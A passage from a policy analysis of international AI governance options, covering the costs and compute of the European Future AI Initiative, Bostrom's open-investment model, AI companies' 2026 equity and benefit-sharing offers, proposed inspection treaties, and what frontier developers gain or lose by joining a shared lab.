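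Seven countries that split the 2028 training run equally would pay a little under $1 billion each. That would cover only the run itself, and a developer also pays for experiments, failed attempts and the next model. The authors warn that their projection method is unreliable, and they cite much higher forecasts. *Frontier AI initiative*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), also assumes faster growth, with the cost of developing a frontier model multiplying by 3.5 each year. At that rate, from the same starting point, a 2028 training run would cost more than $20 billion.

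The memo's plan relies partly on public supercomputers for computing power, such as Germany's Jupiter with its 24,000 processors, but much more on the "gigafactories", large computing sites that the EU is planning. The memo projected five of these by 2027, each with at least 100,000 chips.

That schedule has slipped. The EU only opened the tender on 30 July 2026 (Avcioglu, 2026, *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*). It expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and the sites should start operating within 18 months of signing their contracts, which points to the second half of 2028. The sites may also be smaller than the memo assumed. According to Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*, the EU wants four sites with 25,000 to 75,000 chips each and three with 40,000 to 100,000 each. The total, between 220,000 and 600,000 chips, could still match the memo's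 500,000, but later and across more sites than expected.

Some of the public money is uncertain as well. The EU and its member states are to provide up to €10 billion. The Commission has set aside €1 billion so far and wants another €4 billion from the next long-term EU budget, which governments are still negotiating.

The gigafactories won't automatically lead to a common model either. Companies, universities and public authorities would use the sites to train their own models, so the programme is a joint purchase of compute, although the European Commission (2025) described it as "akin to a CERN for AI". A shared lab would need to reserve a large part of that compute for one project, competing with the users the EU is building it for.

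Spreading computers across countries also makes training harder, although several sites can work on one model at once. French and British researchers have tried a version in which each centre keeps control of its own data. Putting the chips in one place still gives some advantage, so the paper suggests a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member countries.

Staffing is another problem. The authors calculate that 87 of the world's 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. They think a well-funded project with an attractive purpose could "call home" many of them. But the count includes people born elsewhere who have settled in California, and it doesn't show whether they would move. Citations are also a poor guide to who can run a large training project. Meta's experience is better evidence that staffing matters.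 It had plenty of chips and data but still struggled to reach the frontier, which the authors attribute partly to a shortage of leading researchers. If they are right, a shared lab could spend a great deal on computers and still fail because it couldn't recruit enough of these researchers.

### What companies would get

Abecassis and colleagues mostly treat companies as users of the lab's models. Firms in member countries would get guaranteed, cheap access, and could adapt the models to medicine or manufacturing without paying to train their own from scratch. Companies that contributed data could receive licences or early access in return. The members would have to protect the inventions and secrets that contributors brought, and agree on how to share whatever they developed together. Abecassis and colleagues leave open whether the lab would license its models, run them centrally or publish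 them.

A common model would suit a carmaker or a hospital software company. It is less obviously good for a company that already trains models, such as Mistral in France. Under the proposal, AI companies in member countries could specialise in adapting the common model and building applications, as firms use public roads instead of each building its own. Mistral would save a great deal of money, but it would also give up much of what sets it apart from its customers.

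CFG supports a non-profit lab that does risky research away from the pressure to release products, then hands promising projects to new companies once private investors are ready to fund them. Investors would get a supply of start-ups whose early research the public had funded. An established company could buy or copy these start-ups, or find itself competing with them.

Both groups believe that the lab would have customers because it would make more reliable AI. Banks, hospitals and defence ministries want to control their tools and trust the results before they use them widely, which the memo calls an unmet need. CFG cites a figure from the consultancy Deloitte that adoption of trustworthy systems is 26% higher, but a single figure is weak evidence for a market that is supposed to support a multibillion-euro lab. If reliability sells, the leading companies also have reason to work on it,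 and they have more money to do so.

The memo's other claim about this market, that bridge powers have strong data protection and trusted courts, is more convincing. A customer who worries about a foreign government reading its data may choose a European supplier even if an American model makes slightly fewer mistakes. An American company can't easily offer the same protection because it remains subject to American law.

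### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg founded the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the support of the European Commission. It is the closest thing yet to a lab built without the United States and China. The French presidency described it in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026) as a historic public-private venture for sovereign European research.

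It probably grew out of an earlier plan, the "European Frontier AI Initiative" discussed in CFG's commentary. France, Germany and the Commission meant to launch that initiative in the first quarter of 2026, also as a public-private non-profit. If the two are the same project, it started most of a year late, and "Frontier" in its name was changed to "Future".

The founders are setting up two bodies, according to the fullest account of the launch, by the Lebanese news site Libnanews. The states will first create a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that lets EU countries run digital projects together. Each country has to approve its participation under its own procedures, and other states can join later. The consortium will collect computing time from its members and from machines the EU shares.

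The consortium will then be the shareholder of the lab, a non-profit European company. The lab will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. An advisory committee will help to choose the lab's leaders, its first research topics and the rules for using public resources. The committee's members include Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany's Max Planck network. The researchers and entrepreneurs on the committee don't represent their employers.

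Private partners have pledged about €800 million over five years. They include AMD, the American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the IT arm of the German group that owns the Lidl supermarkets. The Polish newspaper Super Express attributes the whole sum to these two, while Libnanews lists them among the founding partners without saying who is contributing what. The pledge combines money with computing time and help from engineers, and the partners haven't disclosed how much cash the lab will receive.

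The seven governments are considering whether to contribute 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. (A GPU-hour is one processor working for one hour.) They would reserve this time on public machines instead of building a datacentre for the lab. They haven't decided how to divide the hours among themselves or which sites will provide them.

The French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion. It isn't clear whether this includes the GPU-hours. If it does, the companies' €800 million leaves about €200 million for 500 million hours, or about 40 cents an hour, well below what cloud companies have usually charged for a modern AI chip. Perhaps the governments left the hours out because they are only considering them, or perhaps they counted them at cost.

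The founders also haven't said which licences will cover the lab's findings, models or weights. They want to practise open science and to create companies from the results, but an investor in a spin-off would rather competitors couldn't download everything that a university would like to. The founders plan to announce more contributors when the lab starts work in the second quarter of 2027. Before then, they have to create both bodies, appoint the leaders and secure the computing time.

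CFG had listed five things the earlier initiative needed to get right before it launched: a precise mission, a good way to share resources, security, leadership, and governance that doesn't wait for everyone to agree. EFAI has launched with its mission, resource sharing and leadership still largely unsettled. It may also be departing from CFG's advice on security, since CFG expected sensitive research that would attract spies, and open science publishes much of that research.

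### Why AMD and Schwarz might pay

Neither named partner is a frontier developer, and as far as the launch accounts show, neither will own part of the lab. AMD is probably interested in selling chips. The Commission official cited by Antena 3 called American suppliers such as Nvidia "omnipresent" in Europe and suggested that others could take part when the sites next upgrade. AMD is already expanding in Europe. Rißka's *LUMI AI Factory* reported that its processors will run Finland's LUMI AI Factory, a €387.8 million supercomputer. They will also run a French machine announced in November 2025. If EFAI's researchers write their software for AMD's chips, their universities and start-ups will find it easier to buy more AMD chips.

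No one at AMD has given this as the reason, but it would explain why a company might contribute chips and engineers without asking for shares. It would also mean that a project for European independence is helping one American supplier compete with another. Schwarz Digits, which sells cloud services to customers who want their data in Europe, could gain from almost any growth in European AI.

The European companies that might have strengthened the lab most were busy with other projects. At the same Paris summit, Mistral agreed to develop computing capacity with ASML and to build models with BMW and Siemens for designing and testing vehicles, according to Hürriyet Daily News. In these deals a company can choose its partner and negotiate what it gets in return. Eighty companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion, several times the private pledge to EFAI. Some of that money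 may be as loosely defined as EFAI's, so the comparison is only a rough sign of where companies expect a return.

### What 100 million GPU-hours would buy

100 million GPU-hours is enough to run about 11,400 GPUs nonstop for a year. The table compares this with other collections of chips. The national totals come from the research organisation Epoch AI, as cited in the Oxford memo. They count only clusters that Epoch could identify, and are given in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

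| Chips | Number | EFAI's 11,400 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter, Germany | 24,000 | 48% |
| Smallest planned EU gigafactory | 25,000 | 46% |
| Largest planned EU gigafactory | 100,000 | 11% |
| G7 countries without the US, October 2025 | 79,000 | 14% |
| China, October 2025 | 231,000 | 5% |
| United States, October 2025 | 1,079,000 | 1% |

The comparison is approximate because the founders haven't said which chips they would provide, and a new chip can do the work of several older ones. Still, EFAI's allowance would clearly be enormous for a university group but small for a frontier developer. With cooling and other equipment, a modern AI chip uses roughly 1 to 2 kilowatts, so 11,400 of them need at most about 23 megawatts, compared with the 10,000 megawatts OpenAI plans for Stargate.

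An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training usually achieves perhaps 40% of that. A hundred million hours would therefore provide about 1.4 × 10²⁶ calculations for training, which is about seven times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4 and one-seventh of the limit above which MacAskill's treaty would require permission. Even if the lab spent all five years of its hours on a single model, it would stay below that limit. Faster chips would raise these figures in proportion, but the lab would also need many of its hours for experiments.

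The timing of the chip-hours matters almost as much as their number. If the lab could use 50,000 chips at once, it would have them for 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks, enough for one serious training run a year. If the same hours were split into small slots on machines in seven countries, the lab could support hundreds of research projects but would struggle to train a large model.

EFAI's budget supports the same conclusion. If the first phase lasts five years, its €1 billion comes to about €200 million a year. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to an open letter described in IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). EFAI's yearly budget would be around a thousandth of that, or less. On the Oxford projections, the entire first-phase budget would pay for about one leading training run at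 2026 prices, and the lab won't open until 2027.

### Would the lab stay behind the frontier?

On these numbers, EFAI can't compete with the leading companies at what they do now. The 59 European founders and scientists who signed the open letter would presumably agree. "We cannot win a heavyweight fight with featherweight budgets," they wrote, two weeks before the launch. They want a dedicated sum for AI in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, and warn that whatever governments leave out of the current negotiations won't exist before 2035. But they also asked for science-led AI institutes funded jointly by the EU and its members, so they evidently think a body like EFAI is worth having. One signatory, Schölkopf, now sits on EFAI's advisory committee.

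EFAI's founders aren't trying to copy the leading companies. Telecompaper described the lab as working on frontier models to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers, but the research plans that Libnanews reported are a less direct route to that goal. They include new training methods, simulation, tools for scientific research, and models of the physical world, which predict how a scene will change after an action instead of only producing text. The founders want to fund work that is too large for a university team and too far from a product for most investors.

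Abecassis and colleagues defend this sort of choice. They say that more computing power has brought large gains but may not continue to, and that progress in reasoning could depend on new methods. They cite Mistral and China's DeepSeek, which came fairly close to the best models while spending less. Bengio has acted on a similar idea by founding LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer designs for AI. A lab without shareholders to please could try several such approaches and drop those that fail.

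A promising method usually has to work at large scale before anyone can be sure of it, so CFG says that the lab needs enough money to scale up its breakthroughs as well as make them. If EFAI publishes a discovery, an American company with far more chips could apply it first, but if EFAI keeps it secret, it gives up some of the openness that is meant to attract researchers. The Oxford paper proposes sharing results among the members and protecting industrial secrets. That is probably the safer course for a lab that wants to catch up, but EFAI's founders seem to prefer more openness.

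The paper also argues that a partnership would be worthwhile even if it never reached the frontier, because it would train people, collect good data, help governments use AI and give its members more influence over international rules. That is plausible, and a reasonable case for funding a research institute. But the paper acknowledges that only models able to compete at the frontier would make members less vulnerable to dependency and weakness, which was the reason for building the lab.

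The paper may concede too much here. A model that is a year behind could still keep hospitals and ministries running if a foreign supplier cut them off, and a supplier that knew this might be less likely to try. But a government can already get that protection by downloading a public model. A shared lab would add protection mainly if developers stopped releasing good weights, as the paper predicts. Starting a lab then would be late, since the members would need several years to hire a team, obtain chips and learn to train large models. Starting one now is therefore a form of insurance, and €200 million a year is cheap for seven European states. But it would give them little protection unless EFAI gets enough chips in one place to train a model at least as good as the last one they could download.

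## The case for leaving companies to build and sharing access, ownership and oversight

A country that can't build a competitive model might still own part of a company that can. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) develops this idea into an alternative to a shared lab. Companies would go on building AGI, people and governments anywhere could buy shares in them, and the host government (probably the US government) would set the safety rules. Bostrom calls this basically the status quo with improvements. He holds the view tentatively and wrote it up so that people could compare it with more radical plans.

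### Bostrom's five elements

The model starts with wide international shareholding. Individuals, pension funds and governments could all invest, including governments that compete with the United States, though any one country might be limited to 20%. Bostrom thinks a rival with a stake in the leading company would have a little less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Some shares could carry more votes than others. In his example, an ordinary share has one vote, a higher class has 10, and the top class, which might go to founders and other important parties, has 1,000.

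Foreigners will buy shares only if they expect to keep them, so the model also needs protection against seizure by the state. Governments could promise not to nationalise the company or single it out for crushing taxes. The company could keep some datacentres and weights abroad. Bostrom also suggests a remote switch much like MacAskill's. Suppose nine countries each hold a key, and the datacentres run only while at least four of them keep sending a signed message. A shutdown would require six countries to stop, so no single country could use the threat of one to extort the company, but six together could resist a seizure.

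Stronger corporate governance would mean a board that meets more often and has its own means of checking on management. Ideally, charities that aim to benefit humanity would own a large block of shares. The company could also register as a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. This American legal form gives directors more freedom to weigh the public good against profit.

The host government would set the rules. It could block a release, stop development until a company met its standards, and vet staff to keep out spies. Bostrom doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up if AI began to improve very fast. He compares the problem to a military campaign, which nobody can run by issuing regulations. Officials might then have to work inside the company or sit on an oversight board, and at the extreme the company and the government would form a public-private partnership.

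Finally, states could add agreements, such as arms control treaties or common safety rules, when they became politically feasible. The companies wouldn't have to wait for them, whereas MacAskill's project needs a treaty among its founders before it can begin.

### Why it might suit companies better

Bostrom's main argument is about incentives. Like Belfield, he thinks the companies would find a purely state-run Manhattan Project for AGI hard to accept. It would also need enormous public funding. A CERN for AGI would have both problems and take longer to set up, and Bostrom doubts that an organisation with staff from many countries could keep its models from spies. An Intelsat for AGI would be closer to a business, but existing companies would work for it as contractors, which he expects them to find less attractive than running their own projects.

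Under open investment they would keep those projects, and private investors could supply most of the money. This seems right, though incomplete. OpenAI is planning Stargate without a treaty, and in October 2026 Anthropic hoped to sell shares to the public as soon as November, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. Share sales like this bring the industry closer to Bostrom's model even if no one adopts it.

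Foreign governments may like the model less because a company pays tax mainly in the country where it is incorporated. Bostrom accepts that other states might get better tax terms from an international consortium modelled on Intelsat.

Bostrom also argues that investors can rely on property law more than on treaties. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, and in 1946 it ended the cooperation on atomic energy that Roosevelt had promised Churchill. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes property, and this protects foreign owners too. Bostrom lists exceptions, such as the losses of Japanese Americans interned in the Second World War, but he considers them rare.

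This protection doesn't guarantee access to the models. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its models on national security grounds. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreigners from Americans in real time, so it shut out everyone, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's Sam Altman proposes giving Trump administration 5% equity stake* reported. The government later lifted the restrictions, and by early July Anthropic had restored one of the two models, Fable 5. A foreign shareholder would have kept every share and still lost the use of the models. Bostrom's safeguards therefore cover the seizure of a company, but not the dependency that worries middle powers. The episode is also better evidence for that worry than the Oxford memo's analogies.

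### Who would restrain the companies?

Bostrom argues that the government would still govern AI under his model, but by regulating companies instead of running a lab. Either the company or the host government could block a dangerous AI system, the company by deciding not to build or release it and the government by forbidding it. Bostrom sees this double veto as an advantage over a Manhattan Project, where the government alone decides.

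The government's veto is clearly real, since Washington took two Anthropic models off the market with one letter. The company's veto is more doubtful, because a developer that holds back a profitable model loses money and perhaps its lead, and Bostrom admits that a competitor may then sell the same thing. The two vetoes also offer less protection if the government wants the model for its armed forces and the company wants the contract.

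Another objection concerns who gets rich. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader said he had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because he feared adding to the danger from AI. By August 2025 the company was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. He found it hard to accept a plan that lets founders and early investors keep such gains when, in his view, they had made a catastrophe more likely. A reply suggested extra taxes on the largest fortunes, which the model allows as long as they stop short of confiscation.

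His example also points to a practical problem, because someone who buys shares when a company goes public pays a price that already includes the earlier growth. Opening the company to everyone at that stage shares only the later growth.

### Sharing revenue, ownership or use

People who can't afford shares would need another way to benefit. Benefit sharing means giving states or people who did not build an AI system part of its revenue, ownership or use. These three forms differ in what the recipient gets and what the company gives up.

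A share of revenue gives the recipient cash to spend on anything, but no say in the company and no access to its models. Anthropic has explored a version called a "digital dividend", in which taxes on the AI sector would fund payments to Americans. Every competitor would owe the tax, so no company would fall behind by paying it. Whether the tax falls on revenue or profit matters to a developer that spends heavily. A company with $50 billion in revenue and $55 billion in costs would owe $2.5 billion under a 5% levy on revenue, but nothing under a 5% tax on profit. A national tax also does nothing for people abroad unless the government shares some of the money with them.

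Equity gives the recipient part of the company's future value, and sometimes voting rights. The recipient might wait years for any income and could lose most of the value if the company failed. The company pays no cash, but its existing owners end up with a smaller percentage of it. If the company issues new shares that give a public fund a 5% stake, an investor who had 10% is left with 9.5%.

Access to a model can help a hospital or ministry right away if it has the staff and electricity to use it. Offering the same model to one more country costs the company little, although each request uses processors that could have served a paying customer. The company can also end the access, as happened to Anthropic's foreign users. A gift of compute makes recipients more independent, because they can train and keep their own models. It also costs the company more, because it can't sell that compute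 to anyone else and may be helping a future competitor.

### The equity offers of 2026

In July 2026 news outlets reported that Altman had suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. Wright (2026), in *America First*, put the stake at about $42.6 billion, based on the company's $852 billion valuation in March. Altman had discussed the idea with President Trump, two members of his cabinet and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. The accounts draw mainly on a Financial Times report, not an OpenAI announcement.

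The offer was conditional on Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI handing over similar stakes, and it was unclear whether they would agree. The shares might go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's income from oil and other resources and pays residents a dividend. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, the talks were at a very early stage and any deal would need Congress's approval.

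Divided among roughly 340 million Americans, $42.6 billion would be a one-time payment of about $125 each, whereas Sanders has proposed a fund that would pay $1,000 every year. A stake in all the leading companies would be worth much more than a stake in OpenAI alone, and its value could rise. Engadget gives the example of the chipmaker Intel, in which the government took a 10% stake in 2025. Trump has claimed that this stake grew from $8.9 billion to more than $60 billion.

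The Intel deal also suggests why a company might volunteer. Trump stopped calling for Intel's chief executive to resign after the government got its shares. OpenAI had just delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 models at Washington's request, so it had reason to want friendlier relations. A government with billions of dollars in AI shares might be friendlier, but that is a drawback if it also has to decide whether a model is too dangerous to sell.

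Anthropic made a different offer on 18 October, pledging 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers who lose out to AI. This pledge is better documented than OpenAI's because The New Indian Express quoted the company's blog post. It doesn't depend on what competitors do, but according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026), Anthropic's shareholders must approve it.

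The board may, but need not, add another 2% for every 50% that the company's value rises above a baseline. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* pointed out that Anthropic had disclosed neither the baseline nor how it would count the increases. Suppose the company's value reaches four times the baseline. If each step is half of the original baseline, the value has passed six steps and the fund could hold 17%. If each step is half of the previous level, it has passed only three and the fund could hold 11%.

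The fund will also be a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, so Anthropic would decide who receives the money. It has yet to say how it would choose recipients or when payments would start. American company law generally stops a firm from voting its own shares when a subsidiary holds them, so the pledge probably transfers money but no voting power. Anthropic's fund could help people in any country, while OpenAI's plan would benefit only Americans. But OpenAI's plan would give an outside body a claim on the company, and nobody would have a right to help from Anthropic's fund.

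### Altman's offer of access

Altman also had a plan for sharing the models themselves. In a Financial Times op-ed on 1 July 2026, he proposed "a US-led international forum" that would set safety standards, provide impartial analysis of AI's abilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that government representatives and independent experts would sit on it. According to Al Bayan's Arabic translation of the full text, countries would earn membership by following the rules, and their companies would get dependable access to advanced systems in return for regular audits and certification. Altman suggested the G7 countries could start the forum.

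He had raised the idea at the G7 summit in France in June, a few days after the order against Anthropic. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters afterwards that he hoped common standards would help ensure continued access to frontier models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. Continued access was probably the most attractive part of the idea for the other leaders there.

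*O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* (2026), from the Portuguese news site ECO, points out that Altman wants to spread the benefits and avoid a concentration of power, yet gives Washington the lead. His op-ed doesn't say whether the United States could still cut off a member that had kept all the rules. If it could, members would have accepted American-led standards without gaining much security. If not, the forum would give middle powers security they lack now, at far lower cost than a lab of their own.

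Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. G20 leaders created that board after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate the rules for banks. Its recommendations aren't legally binding, and its members apply them through their own regulators. The comparison suggests that the forum would be easy to set up but that its standards would be hard to enforce. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, urged the G7 to accept the industry's help with standards only if the agreement was enforceable, according to SiliconANGLE.

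The proposed forum is also vaguer than what OpenAI had asked for a month earlier. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international organisation that could help the world slow down frontier development when safety work fell behind. The op-ed says only that the forum could "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing". In September Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable and again called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

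### Inspectors before a shared lab

Hassabis's framework of July 2026 is more definite about slowing down. He proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release and have the power to coordinate a slowdown. Taking part would be voluntary at first and mandatory later.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up an authority modelled on the regulator for American stockbrokers, which brokers fund through fees. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join that regulator, and a federal agency supervises it. Fees could let an AI body offer salaries that a government inspectorate can't match, which matters because few people outside the companies know how to test these models. But fees would also make the testers financially dependent on the firms they test. The voluntary stage looks like the weakest part of Hassabis's plan, because a slowdown that binds only volunteers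 would let companies that stayed out take the lead.

A treaty could make inspection compulsory from the start. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes one that would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Auditors would check the model, the company's protection against theft and the way the company governs itself. A network of national AI safety institutes, which several countries including Britain and Japan already have, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Companies would not have to give their secrets to competitors.

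Other researchers want both inspection and a shared lab. Scholefield and colleagues review their proposals, under which only a joint lab could train models above a certain size. The table lists these limits alongside two others that were mentioned earlier or are in force. The last column compares each limit with Belfield's estimate for GPT-4.

| Calculations in training | Source of the limit | What happens above it | Compared with GPT-4 |
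|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | Tolga Bilge's draft treaty | Only a joint lab may train | 0.5% |
| 10²⁴ | Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | Only a multinational consortium may train | 5% |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The developer has extra duties | 50% |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Bilge's draft treaty | Nobody may train | 125% |
| 10²⁷ | MacAskill's draft treaty | Training needs the project's approval | 50 times |

The limits proposed by Bilge and by Miotti and Wasil would take away every frontier developer's main business. Even the hours EFAI may receive in one year would exceed the threshold for Bilge's outright ban more than five times over. Companies would fight such a treaty much harder than they would fight audits, which is a good reason to begin with audits.

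A shared lab would also do little to end the race without inspectors, who would be useful even if there were no lab. Bostrom points out that a CERN for AGI wouldn't stop companies or other countries from carrying on by themselves. Only a binding agreement could do that, and its members would have to check that everyone was keeping it.

It is less certain whether inspectors could do the job. Altman often cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, but AI training is harder to see than the nuclear plants its inspectors visit. Inspectors could probably count chips and estimate how much training had taken place, since large numbers of chips are hard to hide and come from few suppliers. But that estimate becomes less informative as better methods let developers get the same result with less compute. Miotti and Wasil would have governments review the limit at least once a year, while the researchers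 Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest that it might need changing every couple of months, which is more often than most treaties are changed.

Judging whether a finished model is safe is harder still. Britain's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe. A small change in the wording of a question can alter a result, and nobody can foresee every way a model might cause harm. The science may have improved since, but Altman's forum would depend heavily on certification. Auditors could certify a company's security and management more easily than its models.

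A body with the power to order a pause would also have to decide who must prove what. The researcher Righetti wants tests that would convince any politician, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps untrained people make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to show that their models are safe. This requirement would allow a pause much sooner than Righetti's tests would, but companies would have more reason to oppose the requirement.

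Starting with inspection may not save much time either. Bostrom thinks an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency could take years or decades to grow from current UN efforts. A shared lab might even help inspection by training people who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that inspectors check.

### The race and the small shareholder

Leaving companies to build frontier AI also lets them keep racing. Bostrom offers a version of his model with only one company for anyone who wants to end the race. Governments would subsidize that company, restrict its competitors' access to chips, and let it buy those competitors without objections from competition authorities. This might end the race in the host country. But the claim that the model suits companies would then hold only for the one governments picked, and the others would have as much reason to resist as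 under a Manhattan Project. Bostrom doesn't choose between the versions.

OpenAI's offer of shares shows how hard it is for one company to move first. Giving up 5% of its equity would not have slowed its research, yet Altman still wanted his rivals to do the same. A pause would be a much bigger sacrifice. A standards body or forum could make companies pause together, but only if it covered every serious competitor, and neither the G7 nor a group of American companies includes China.

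Wide ownership spreads the money further than a national project would. Bostrom measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the global figure would be about 0.96. He puts the figure for existing share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. That is only a modest improvement on the national project, the least inclusive alternative, and these figures don't measure how votes are distributed.

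Votes can be far more concentrated than money. Suppose a company used Bostrom's illustrative share classes and issued 900 shares with one vote each, 90 with 10 votes each and 10 with 1,000 votes each. The last 10 shares would carry 1% of the profits and 85% of the votes, while the 900 ordinary shares would carry 90% of the profits and 8% of the votes. Founders already hold controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta. Many small investors also own their shares through funds, and three American fund managers together cast about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies. Intelsat's treaty required the United States to find allies despite its majority, but ordinary company law lets a founder with a majority of the votes make most decisions alone.

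## What a frontier company gains and loses by joining

Even with government money, a shared lab can't start without companies that already know how to train frontier models. These companies will join willingly only if they expect to do at least as well inside the partnership as outside it, a requirement called the participation condition.

Whether a company gains by joining depends on how it would do outside once the partnership exists, which may differ from how it is doing today. If its rivals have joined, a company that stays out might find chips scarcer or customers easier to win, so the appeal of the same offer can depend on what other companies do. Doing well can also mean more than profit, since some directors care about safety or their company's public image.

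### What a partnership could offer

Compute is a strong reason to join for a company like Mistral or Canada's Cohere, which can't raise money on the scale of the American leaders, but a weak one for the leaders themselves. Anthropic had made compute commitments of roughly $800 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's IPO filing. They include up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that the fees will reach about $3.1 billion a month. The €800 million that companies have pledged to EFAI over five years would cover about nine days of fees at that rate.

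The leading companies probably want electricity and building permits more. Anthropic warned investors that opposition to datacentres had "become more organized and coordinated across jurisdictions", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A government can speed up a permit or a grid connection even when money can't.

Guaranteed purchases help small developers with few customers and chip makers, which have to order factory capacity long before they sell anything. A leading developer's interest in them is more political. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its AI. The Trump administration labelled it a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, while OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles.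 Here’s what’s changing*). After that, a company might value a purchase promise more if several governments made it and no single one could cancel it.

Liability protection matters most to rich companies. A start-up with few assets can go bankrupt, so a claim for $100 billion is hardly worse for it than a claim for $10 billion. Google or Microsoft would have to pay from the profits of its other businesses. Anthropic, which also has substantial assets, told investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. Governments could cap what a member owes, as the US Congress did for nuclear power operators in 1957. But a cap gives companies less reason to be careful, so governments would want to make it conditional on meeting safety standards.

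Market access matters to any developer with many foreign customers. The June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw two models showed how suddenly such a company can lose those customers, and a treaty promise not to issue such orders would be a substantial benefit.

Joining would also ease some of the pressure to race for a company that is level with its rivals and believes that rushing is dangerous. OpenAI wrote in November that its pause in training and testing two months earlier had come "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reported. Altman had told Fortune in September that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a sign that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. A developer further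 behind might welcome a joint lab, where it would learn the leaders' methods, but dislike a joint pause, which would keep it behind them.

Finally, members would help write the rules. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still disagree about whether their planned standards authority should test models itself or leave that to others, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). The participants will settle this, and companies that stay out may have to accept their decision. Large developers care most, because rules for frontier models apply mainly to them. They would also want a government to take part, since competition law limits what rivals may agree among themselves.

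### What a company would give up

Of the things a company gives up by joining, trade secrets are the hardest to compensate for, and the company with the best methods loses the most. Drug companies that put patents into a shared pool can still sue someone who misuses them, but a training method can't be made secret again once competitors have learned it. Anthropic already worries about losing secrets. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported its warnings about state-backed hackers and people who might get hired under a false identity. A shared lab would add to that risk by giving competitors' engineers authorized access.

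Slower decisions would most hurt a company that expects AI to speed up its own research. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's business plan centers on this speedup, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals without it. If Anthropic is right, it could lose its position while waiting three months for the members to vote. A company that mainly adapts models for hospitals or carmakers could wait that long.

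Members would lose some independence too. Anthropic was able to refuse the military's terms in February because it decided for itself who could use its models and for what. In a US-led partnership, the government might make that decision. This would matter less to OpenAI, which was willing to sign a deal with the military.

Some staff would leave if their company joined. A young company pays its researchers partly in shares that may multiply in value, and a non-profit lab can't match that. Google would have less trouble, because its shares are already publicly traded and it has other work for people who don't want to move. Belfield also expects security checks, which would drive some people away whoever the employer was.

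A company deciding whether to join would also have to consider its investors. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A 10% stake at that valuation would cost $140 billion, more than a hundred times the French presidency's figure for the value of EFAI's first phase. The same stake would have cost about $85 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, so a partnership that spent those six months negotiating could have seen the price rise by $55 billion. A partnership doesn't have to buy shares, but if joining led investors to value OpenAI 10% lower, the partnership would have to offer something worth about $140 billion to make up for it.

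### A three-company example

Even a generous offer can fail when each company hopes the others will accept it. Suppose three equally strong companies are deciding whether to join. The numbers in this example are invented and represent everything a company cares about.

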